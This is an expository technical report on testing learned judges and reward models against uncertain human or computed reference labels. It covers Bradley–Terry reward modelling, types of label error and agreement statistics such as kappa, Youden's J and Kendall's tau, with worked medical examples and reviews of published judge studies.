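# Testing learned judges and reward models against ground truth when the reference labels are uncertain

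## Learned evaluators, the labels they are checked against, and how those labels go wrong

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. Developers use them where human grading would be too slow or expensive. There are two main kinds. A *reward model* gives an output a numerical score and is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs. A *judge* is a general-purpose language model that is given written grading instructions and either grades an output or picks the better of two. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models serve much the same purpose as automatic evaluation metrics, including judges, and that researchers in the two areas learn too little from each other.

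To check whether an evaluator is reliable, people compare its verdicts with *reference labels*, which are verdicts from another source treated as the truth. These labels may be wrong, disputed or missing, so a disagreement alone does not show whether the evaluator or the label is wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs an assistant that answers patients' medical questions. A judge scores every answer from 1 to 10, and three physicians independently rate the same answers on the same scale. One answer gets a 9 from the judge and 8, 8 and 4 from the physicians. The judge may be right and the third physician may have misread the answer, or she may have seen a danger that everyone else missed, or she may hold a stricter view of what a good answer has to contain, in which case nobody has made a mistake. Anyone testing the judge has to tell these cases apart or use a method that works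 without distinguishing them.

### Reward models and judges

To build a reward model, developers collect prompts with two answers each and a record of which answer a person preferred. They take a language model, add a small output layer that returns a single number, and adjust the whole so that preferred answers get higher numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every answer has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is the exponential of a score r, this becomes

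P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. A pair in which the chosen answer leads by 3 adds about 0.05 to that sum. If it trails by 3, the pair adds about 3.05, so the wrongly ordered pairs do most of the pulling.

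The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a given prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A raw reward of 4.2 therefore does not by itself show whether an answer is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, to be judged by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model used for optimisation only has to put answers in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. A correct ordering is enough to choose between two replies to a patient, but not to decide whether the better reply is safe to send.

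The formula also carries assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four:

- preferences are transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C;
- a single number determines them;
- the odds depend only on the difference between two scores;
- choices are independent across pairs, with no effect of who made them.

The last of these leaves no room for a strict physician and a lenient one.

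Lambert describes outcome reward models, a variant for tasks with right and wrong answers. These models learn to predict whether a solution ends in a correct answer from labels of success or failure, so they don't need paired comparisons. If a label is wrong, the model learns directly from the error.

A judge needs only a prompt and no preference training. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt that asks the model to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, disregard the order and length of the two answers, explain itself briefly, and then name a winner or a tie. Judges can also grade one answer at a time (*pointwise* grading, as in the medical example) or rank a whole list. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) note in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the prompt may or may not include a reference answer for comparison. The prompt does not guarantee that a judge's 7 out of 10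 means the same as a physician's, even though a pointwise scale looks more absolute than a Bradley–Terry score.

### Measuring, picking and training

The simplest use of an evaluator is measurement. The company calculates the share of answers that the judge passes and compares this month's assistant with last month's. A bad judge distorts the comparison but does not change the assistant's answers.

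In *best-of-N* sampling, the assistant writes N answers to the same question, the evaluator scores them, and the patient sees the one with the highest score. This leaves the underlying model unchanged, but it makes the evaluator's large overestimates matter much more than its small ones. An answer that deserves a 3 will almost never win if it gets a 4, but will win nearly every time if it gets a 10.

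Training goes further. In reinforcement learning the assistant produces answers, the evaluator scores them, and an optimiser shifts the assistant's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Since the evaluator is only a proxy, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

reward = r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training, π₀ the frozen starting model and λ the weight on the penalty for drifting from π₀. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers estimate it from the trained model's own answers, as the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). An answer that is a hundred times as likely under the trained model as under the starting model adds about 4.6λ to the penalty. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement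 learning from human feedback used a penalty of this kind as of 2026. The penalty limits overoptimisation, in which scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, but it cannot correct a wrong score.

### Where reference labels come from

Each source of labels takes something for granted.

| Source | What it supplies | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary raters | A score, or a choice between two outputs | Raters understand the criterion, pay attention and can recognise quality |
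| Experts | The same, from people with relevant training | The training covers the case at hand and settles it |
| Answer keys | A stored answer to compare with the output | The key is right, and the comparison accepts every equivalent form of it |
| Test suites | Pass or fail from running the output, usually code | Passing the tests means doing the task, and every correct solution passes |
| Other models | A verdict from one model or a vote among several | Their mistakes differ from those of the evaluator under test |

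Benchmarks often combine several ways of producing labels. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did this in *RewardBench 2*, a test set for reward models. For factual accuracy, they asked two language models separately and kept a label only where both agreed. For instructions such as answering without the letter u, they wrote small checking programs. For mathematics, they started with a majority vote among answers and then verified every item by hand because of what they call "the brittle nature of answer extraction". A program that looks for the final answer in a page of working can easily pick up the wrong thing.

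*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure for human labels, in which several people rate each item and the judge's evaluators combine the ratings into one "gold" label. If three physicians rate an answer 8, 8 and 4, a majority vote gives 8 and an average gives 6.7. With a pass mark of 7, the answer passes by majority vote but fails by average. Either way, the single label doesn't show that one physician rated the answer much lower.

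Chehbouni and colleagues argue that human ratings of generated text often rest on vague instructions and undefined criteria, so a learned judge may match the ratings closely without anyone being able to say what quality they both measure.

### Terminal labels

Some labels matter more than others. A *terminal label* is a reference label at either end of a quality scale, such as a physician's 10 or 1, or at the end of a task, where a record states that the work finally succeeded or failed. This report uses the term for convenience. It is not standard, although Lambert uses the similar term "terminal reward" for the score a reward model supplies for reinforcement learning.

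The top of the scale is hard to label, partly because excellent outputs are rare. If one medical answer in a hundred deserves a 10, a random sample of 300 holds about three of them, too few to show how the judge treats such answers. Annotators may also lack the expertise to recognise excellent answers. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that annotators without the necessary training in a specialised field make systematically more mistakes. A general practitioner rating an answer about a rare metabolic disorder may be unable to tell a superb answer from a fluent but subtly mistaken one, and this will happen more often as the assistant improves. The scale also has a maximum, so two answers of quite different quality can both earn a 10.

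The main problem with reference labels is scarcity. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balanced Accuracy* why it is difficult to assemble a set of trusted labels with equal numbers of good and bad cases. Nobody knows the labels before collecting them, and rare behaviours such as safety violations are expensive to find. Discarding common cases to balance the set wastes paid-for labels, while duplicating rare ones makes the sample unlike the outputs the judge will score in use.

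For long tasks, the weak point is the check at the end. Suppose the medical assistant reads a patient's records, looks for drug interactions and files a referral, and a script then searches the hospital database for a referral with a particular code. The script will fail an assistant that does everything properly but files under an equivalent code, and may well pass one that files the expected code for the wrong patient. The label for forty steps of work depends on one text comparison, and there are no second and third physicians whose ratings could expose the error.

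### Slips, systematic error and indeterminacy

Labels go wrong in ways that call for different remedies. Chew and colleagues borrow a model from psychology and survey research that treats labelling as measurement. On an underlying scale, the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t is

label = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t),

where μ is the item's true value, β the error that the item itself provokes (because it is ambiguous or difficult), ρ the rater's stable tendency and σ the noise of the moment.

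*Random slips* are the σ term. A tired physician misreads a unit or clicks 4 when she means 8, and would rate the same answer differently the next day. Averaging several ratings reduces this error. If the slips are independent, the average of three ratings has a third of the slip variance of a single rating.

*Systematic error* does not average out in this way. A severe physician (the ρ term) is severe every time, so asking her again does not help, but adding physicians with other habits dilutes her influence. Adding raters does not remove an error they all share. If the company's rating guide contains an outdated dose limit, all three physicians may mark down a correct answer, and thirty physicians with the same guide would do the same. A wrong answer key likewise gives the same wrong verdict every time. Close agreement among labels is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

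*Indeterminacy* is the case where more than one rating of the same item is reasonable, so no single label is correct. For example, an answer about mild back pain might reassure the patient and tell her to come back in two weeks if it persists. One physician gives it an 8 because it is clear and proportionate, while another gives it a 5 because it leaves out the rare causes. Both ratings are defensible under the instruction to "rate the quality of the answer." Guerdan and colleagues point out that the usual rating form hides this indeterminacy, because a physician who finds both 6 and 8 defensible still has to choose one. Asking for every rating the physician considers reasonable would show the range.

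In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) objected to treating all such differences as noise. Her term "human label variation" covers genuine disagreement, subjectivity and cases with several plausible answers. Chew and colleagues model this variation by replacing the shared truth μ(j) with an individual one, μ(j) + δ(i, j), where δ is the stable difference in how rater i reads item j. Raters can still show slips and tendencies, because a rater can fail to express even her own view. Raters need not disagree when a question has many right answers. For example, "Name a colour of the rainbow", from Malik and colleagues, has seven correct replies, and raters can agree on how to mark all of them.

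Nobody can tell from the scores 8, 8 and 4 alone which kind of problem is present. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) propose having annotators explain every label and then, in a second round, judge whether each pair of label and explanation makes sense. If the third physician withdraws her 4 on seeing it again, it was probably a slip. If she stands by it and her colleagues accept her reason as valid, either the item is indeterminate or they have learned of a danger they had overlooked. The procedure would not catch an error that every rater shares.

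### Counting a judge's errors

Most tests reduce scores to two classes. Suppose the medical judge passes any answer it scores at 7 or above, and each answer is truly either good or bad. A *false positive* is a bad answer that the judge passes, and a *false negative* is a good answer that it rejects. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of truly bad answers that it rejects.

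Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, 80 good and 20 bad. It passes 72 of the good ones and rejects 12 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.6. It is right 84 times in 100, but a judge that passed everything would be right 80 times. *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, separates the two clearly. It is 0.5 for the first judge, 0 for the one that passes everything, and 1 for a perfect judge. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects the agreement between two raters for chance.

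Collot and colleagues show why J suits the comparison of systems. If a share x of a system's answers is truly good, the judge will pass a share

y = sensitivity · x + (1 − specificity) · (1 − x).

If two systems' true shares differ by Δx, their measured shares therefore differ by J · Δx. With the judge above, a system with 80% good answers scores 80%, and a system with 60% good answers scores 70%. The first score is correct, but the measured gap is 10 points instead of 20. The systems stay in the right order as long as J is positive and the same for both, but a small real difference may shrink until it can't be distinguished from sampling noise.

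The assumption that J stays the same is a substantial one. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how many answers are good, but they do depend on the kinds of good and bad answers being judged. Medical statisticians know this from some diagnostic tests, which perform well on advanced disease and poorly on early cases. Similarly, a judge that catches obvious mistakes will lose specificity when a newer assistant makes subtler ones.

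All these definitions also refer to the truth, but a tester has only reference labels. When the physicians wrongly fail a good answer and the judge passes it, the tester counts a false positive. If one in ten labels is wrong, a flawless judge would show 90% agreement, and the tester couldn't tell from that figure whether the errors came from the judge or the labels.

### Reliability and validity

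*Reliability* is the share of the variance in a set of ratings that reflects real differences between items and not rater noise:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise).

The ratio depends on both the judge and the items. If the medical answers vary in true quality with a variance of 4 and the judge's noise has a variance of 1, reliability is 0.8. If the same judge, with the same noise, scores a batch of uniformly strong answers with a true variance of 0.25, reliability drops to 0.2. For this reason, Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, warns against treating a reliability coefficient as a property of the judge. The best answers in a mixed pool also vary little in quality, so a reliability figure from the whole pool is likely to overstate how well the judge can rank them.

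*Validity* is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error lowers reliability and systematic error lowers validity. A judge can have high reliability and low validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer welded to one reading, which is perfectly stable and measures nothing. A medical judge that always returned 7 would be equally uninformative, and its J would be zero. A judge that rewards length is more troublesome in practice. Its scores vary between answers but repeat on a second run, so its reliability coefficient can be high. Showing that it measures length requires evidence about quality from outside the judge. The physicians' ratings will not provide that evidence if they also tend to be higher for longer answers.

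## Agreement studies: comparing verdicts with one fixed label per item

Most tests of a learned evaluator compare its verdicts with a single stored label for each item. The result depends on both the labels and the measure of agreement, because the same judge can score very differently under different common measures.

### What each measure leaves out

Suppose the physicians' agreed scores for five medical answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the judge gives 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The judge ranks the answers in the same order as the physicians but scores each one two points too high. With a pass mark of 7, the physicians pass one answer and the judge passes three.

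| Measure | Value in the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match on pass or fail | 0.60 | How much agreement luck would produce |
| F1 on pass or fail | 0.50 | Bad answers correctly rejected; the direction of errors |
| Cohen's kappa on pass or fail | 0.29 | The direction of errors |
| Krippendorff's alpha on the scores | 0.64 | Whether the differences are a steady shift or scatter |
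| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | Any steady shift or stretch of the scale |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | The same, and the size of the gaps between scores |
| Kendall correlation | 1.00 | The same; its variants also treat ties differently |

*Exact match* is the share of items on which the verdict equals the label. For a reward model it is usually the share of cases in which the preferred answer gets the highest score, as in RewardBench 2. *F1* combines the counts of right and wrong verdicts:

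F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of good answers passed, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. Both kinds of error count equally, so a lenient judge and a harsh one can have the same F1.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance in this way:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. The judge from the previous section graded 80 good and 20 bad answers, passed 80 in total and was right 84 times. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, grades 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, raw agreement rises to 0.87 and kappa falls to 0.41, while Youden's J stays at 0.5.

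Kappa's dependence on the mix of labels matters in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies of medical judges. The study with the lowest kappa had raw agreement of 0.80. When one label is much more common than the others, kappa can be very low even though the raters almost always agree. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reported two alternatives to kappa for its human annotators. One of these, PABAK, sets chance agreement to the value for evenly split labels, so with two labels it equals 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the raw agreement.

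*Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of raters and for numerical scales. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For numerical scores, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between ratings of the same item, and expected disagreement is the average squared difference between ratings drawn from the whole pool. In the example, observed disagreement is 4 and expected disagreement is 11.1, so alpha is 0.64.

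The correlations measure only whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson measures how close the points lie to a straight line, Spearman does the same with ranks, and Kendall counts the pairs of items that the two sets put in the same or opposite order. A judge that scores every item exactly two points too high therefore gets a perfect correlation on all three.

### Ties and the top of the scale

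In its simplest form, Kendall's tau is the number of item pairs that two raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ties, where a rater gives two items the same score, complicate this calculation. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compared six existing variants of tau, none of which gives a metric credit for correctly predicting a tie.

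Deutsch and colleagues give an example of six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, misordering one of the 15 pairs. A second scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so all six pairs that people tied get different scores. Kendall's tau-b is 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second, and three other variants of tau give the second a perfect 1.0. The researchers proposed measuring the share of pairs that a metric orders or ties correctly, which is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second.

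Tau-b is also undefined when a rater gives every item in a group the same score, and researchers who average over groups usually drop such groups. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few coarse buckets. The scores within difficult groups became identical, so those groups dropped out of the average. The average correlation rose by a wide margin, even though rounding had only removed information from the scores.

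Ties are most common at the top of the scale, where labels are already hardest to use. In the English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues analysed, 53% of pairs had equal human scores, and 40% of all pairs were ties between two translations with no errors. Better systems will produce more of these error-free ties. Judges' scores also tie at the top. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge with 20 score levels rated four candidates at a time, and in 99% of cases at least two of them shared the top score.

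### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the largest agreement study so far, *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 general-purpose models from nine providers in March and April 2026, in 118 runs that produced about 541,000 judgments. They set the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to 0. They also suppressed built-in reasoning where they could, so their results may not apply to judges that reason before answering.

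The three benchmarks differ in what their labels mean. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labeled with human preferences, including ties. JudgeBench supplied 350 items labeled for objective correctness, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The table shows selected results, with each judge's rank by kappa in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench κ | JudgeBench κ | RewardBench κ |
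|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.845 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 0.440 (13) | 0.633 (8) | 0.886 (2) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
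| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 0.338 to 0.413 below exact match for every judge, with a mean gap of 0.386. The mean gap was about 0.24 on JudgeBench and 0.10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and conclude that exact match badly overstates how well judges discriminate.

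The rankings also changed from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose 12. The MT-Bench ranking deserves little weight because all 21 kappas lie within 13.5 points. Neighbouring judges differ by an average of 0.7 points, and with 2,391 items the sampling error of a single kappa is about 1.5 points. On JudgeBench the kappas span 60.4 points. Llama therefore fell mostly because JudgeBench could separate it from better judges and MT-Bench could not. The benchmarks also measure different things, since a judge can predict which of two chatty answers people like without being able to tell which of two proofs is correct.

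Norman and colleagues also repeated the same comparisons three to five times with 17 of the judges. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it had the worst position bias of all 21 models. When they showed it each pair in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time, and 19% of its verdicts changed with the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a 12.5-point bias towards one position. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias was only 0.2 points, so position bias varies widely even within one family of models. At temperature 0, repeating an identical prompt mainly tests whether the software returns the same text twice, so high reliability is unsurprising and is not evidence of validity.

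### How much of the gap is chance?

The size of the kappa gap on MT-Bench needs checking, because the formula fixes it. If exact match and kappa cover the same items, then

exact match − κ = p_e(1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e).

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, observed agreement (p_o) is 0.849 and the reported kappa is 0.511. With two equally common labels, chance agreement (p_e) is 0.5 and kappa should be about 0.70. With three, p_e is one third and kappa should be about 0.77. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third and attribute the gap between p_o and kappa to the balanced labels, but balanced labels lower chance agreement, which narrows the gap. A kappa of 0.511 would require a p_e of 0.69.

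The two figures differ because they cover different items. When they calculate exact match, Norman and colleagues leave out every item that people called a tie, but when they explain kappa, they describe MT-Bench as a three-label task that includes ties. A similar drop was already visible three years earlier in the paper that introduced the benchmark. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes without ties, where chance is 50%, and on 66% with ties, where chance is 33%. These rates give kappas of 0.70 and 0.49.

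For Gemini 3.1 Pro, chance correction accounts for about 15 of the 34 points, and the other 19 come from including the ties again. RewardBench has two labels and no ties, so it can be used to check the formula. GPT-5.4 has an exact match of 0.940 there, from which the formula predicts a kappa of 0.880. The reported kappa is 0.879.

By a rough estimate, the judge matched perhaps three in ten of the human ties. *DIAL* (2026), a study of position bias, counted 357 ties among 1,199 processed MT-Bench labels, or about 30%. At that share, a kappa of 0.511 implies agreement on about 68% of all items. Agreement on 85% of the decisive items accounts for 60 of those percentage points, so the other 8 or 9 must come from the 30 points that are ties. The share of ties may be different in Norman and colleagues' sample, because they used 2,391 of the 3,355 comparisons that *Judging the Judges* (2026) counts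 in the benchmark.

It is hard to tell whether this is a failure of the judge, because ties are the most uncertain labels in the set. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous models. Ties were most common between models of nearly equal strength (the correlation between tie rate and margin of victory was −0.575). Leaving ties out made differences between models look easier to detect than they were. When each tie counted as half a vote for each side, the number of votes needed to find a winner reliably rose from 186 to 300 for the more closely matched pairs.

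A person may call a tie because two answers are equally good, because the difference is too small to be sure of, or because the choice depends on what one values. Learned judges seldom call ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 did so in only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons. However, prompting a judge to call ties more freely can make it miss real differences. Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs in which one answer had a complete chain of evidence and the other lacked a step, and two annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. The judges began to call such pairs ties when strictly instructed to disregard citations and presentation.

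The 0.849 figure measures performance on items where people had a clear preference, while 0.511 also covers items with doubtful labels. Neither number alone is a fair summary. Reporting agreement separately for decisive items and ties would show how much of a low kappa comes from the doubtful labels.

### A correlation test, then a kappa test

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) studied judges that rank answers well but give them the wrong scores. They collected 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets. Three trained annotators and 54 language models compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1.

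A judge first had to reach a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average, and 36 models did. For the second test, Han, Titericz and colleagues calculated the judge's kappa with each annotator, averaged the three values and compared the result with the kappas between the annotators themselves:

z = (κ of the judge − mean κ between people) / standard deviation of κ between people.

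A z between −1 and 1 counted as human-like. Of the 36 models, 23 were in that range, nine were below −1, and four were above 1, agreeing with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. The average kappa between annotators was 0.801.

The motivating example for the second test is a judge that scores everything 0.3 too low and so has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. None of the 36 judges tested was like this. The nine that failed the kappa test were exactly the nine with the lowest correlations, from 0.800 to 0.823, so a correlation threshold of 0.825 alone would have selected the same 27 models. The argument against relying on correlation is sound, as the example of the five medical answers shows, but this experiment doesn't provide evidence for it. The kappa test's cut-off is also fragile, because the standard deviation in its formula comes from only three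 numbers, one for each pair of annotators.

Four models had unusually high agreement. They may have recognised correct answers more reliably than any one annotator, or they may have followed the majority on items where a minority view was reasonable. Han, Titericz and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their benchmark.

### The effect of the grading scale

Absolute scores also depend on the scale that raters use. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, so any differences between scales are not due to rounding.

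They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the variance between items with the total variance, including consistent differences between raters. For the five medical answers, the ICC would be 0.71, while the Pearson correlation is 1.00. Between the average student and the average model, the ICC was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The two differed on average by 11.1% of the scale on 0–5 and 12.2% on 0–10.

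The advantage of the 0–5 scale is modest and does not hold everywhere. On the MT-Bench items, 0–10 gave the best agreement (0.570 against 0.517), but 25 items are too few to distinguish these figures. Agreement varied much more between tasks than between scales. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences have similar meanings but only 0.582 for rating the quality of summaries. On the summaries, the students' averaged scores were highly reliable (0.930), while the models' were not (0.573). This is hard to see in the pooled figure of 0.853 because large, obvious differences between items in the easier tasks dominate the variance.

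### Similar F1, opposite errors

An overall score can also hide the direction of a judge's errors. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges that checked whether a cited web page supports a claim. They planted errors in about 60% of the claims in a long report, and only 18.4% of the 624 citations counted as supporting their claims.

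On this task F1 ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, with overlapping confidence intervals for all eight judges. The judges differed much more in the share of good citations they rejected, from 18.3% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. The published rates are enough to estimate error counts for these two judges.

| Judge | F1 | κ | Good citations rejected (of 115) | Bad citations passed (of 509) | Youden's J |
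|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.580 | about 21 | about 71 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 0.590 | about 54 | about 12 | 0.51 |

The two judges have similar F1 and kappa scores but make different errors. If a developer used them to train a research assistant, the first would reward about six times as many unsupported citations as the second, and the second would withhold reward from nearly half of the sound ones. Youden's J distinguishes the judges, but it weights the false-positive and false-negative rates equally, so the developer still needs both rates.

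The labels are open to question. Six language models labelled every citation, and a human reviewer then checked their verdicts and settled the 378 cases where the models were not unanimous. Two of the six, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also judges under test, and each came first on one of the two tasks. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap does not explain their findings about cost. On the disputed cases, GPT-5-mini still came first at judging whether a source was relevant, but GPT-5.4-mini replaced Claude Opus 4.6 in first place at judging factual support.

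A reviewer who sees a model's verdict before labeling an item may be influenced by it. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people who disagreed with GPT-4 then saw its judgment. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of those changes will have been corrections, but labels made this way are not independent of the judge.

### Grading with and without the answer key

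Computing the reference answers from data avoids much of the uncertainty in the labels. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) calculated the answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices, from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Language-model judges graded these answers with the calculated answers as a key, with retrieved passages and database logs but no key, or with only the question and the answer.

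| Judge | What it received | κ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy it reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
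| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |

Retrieved passages hardly helped Claude Opus 5.5 judge answers, since eight passages cannot confirm a median over hundreds of papers. The accuracy it reported with those passages, 20.8%, was still almost exactly right because it rejected about 307 correct answers and accepted about 321 wrong ones, and these errors nearly cancelled. Checking only the average would not have revealed them.

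How well a judge's errors cancel out depends on the system being tested. One of the six systems could query the database. Given only the question and the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the text-based systems, and estimated its accuracy at 66.4% when the true figure was 52.6%. The judge's specificity therefore varied sharply between systems, which violates the assumption Collot and colleagues need to compare systems fairly. Qwen3-14B did worse. It gave first place to the system that answered from memory, which was actually the worst of the six, with 4.2% of its answers correct.

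The near-perfect kappa with the key shows only that the judge can apply a key, because its task was then to compare an answer with a number and a tolerance. Any error in the key would carry over into its verdicts. Han, Zhou and Yuan looked for such errors and found six computed answers that relied on suspect records, mostly from cells tested under indoor light. Leaving those questions out changed no kappa by more than 0.005.

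### What a fixed label can and cannot show

With a key that clean, label error could not plausibly explain a fall in kappa from 0.982 to 0.557. One fixed label per item is enough to detect differences that large. It is also enough to detect position bias and whether a judge tends to be harsher or more lenient than the labels.

An agreement study cannot establish a judge's true accuracy when the labels are uncertain, because the same agreement rate is consistent with different accuracies. Suppose a judge agrees with the labels on 85% of pass-or-fail items, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If every wrong label falls among the disagreements, the judge was right on those items and its true accuracy is 95%. If the judge repeats every wrong label, its true accuracy is 75%.

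Comparisons between judges are safer if the label errors are random and independent of the judges. If a share e of the labels is wrong in this way, a judge with true accuracy a will show an agreement of e + (1 − 2e)a. With one label in ten wrong, a real difference of five points shrinks to four, but the better judge still scores higher. The order can reverse if one judge shares the labels' errors, for example because it helped to produce them.

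Even ranking judges becomes hard once they match the labels about as well as people match each other. In Zheng and colleagues' data, two people agreed on 81% of decisive MT-Bench votes. Twenty of the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study have exact-match scores between 0.80 and 0.85. Some of their disagreements with the labels will be mistakes, and in others a second rater would have agreed with the judge. One label per item is not enough to tell how many there are of each.

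## Studies with several human ratings per item: what disagreement does to the comparison

When several people rate the same item, a tester can see whether they disagree. Suppose three physicians rate one medical answer 8, 8 and 8 and another 8, 8 and 4, and the judge gives both answers a 4. A comparison with the majority label counts two equal errors, even though the judge is probably wrong about the first answer and agrees with one of the physicians about the second.

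### Splitting items by human agreement

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed splitting items by how much people agree and comparing the judge with people in each group. In one of the datasets, MNLI, five people labelled each item by whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled every item 20 times, and the researchers compared its most frequent label with the human majority. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, for the "matched" part of the dataset.

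| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

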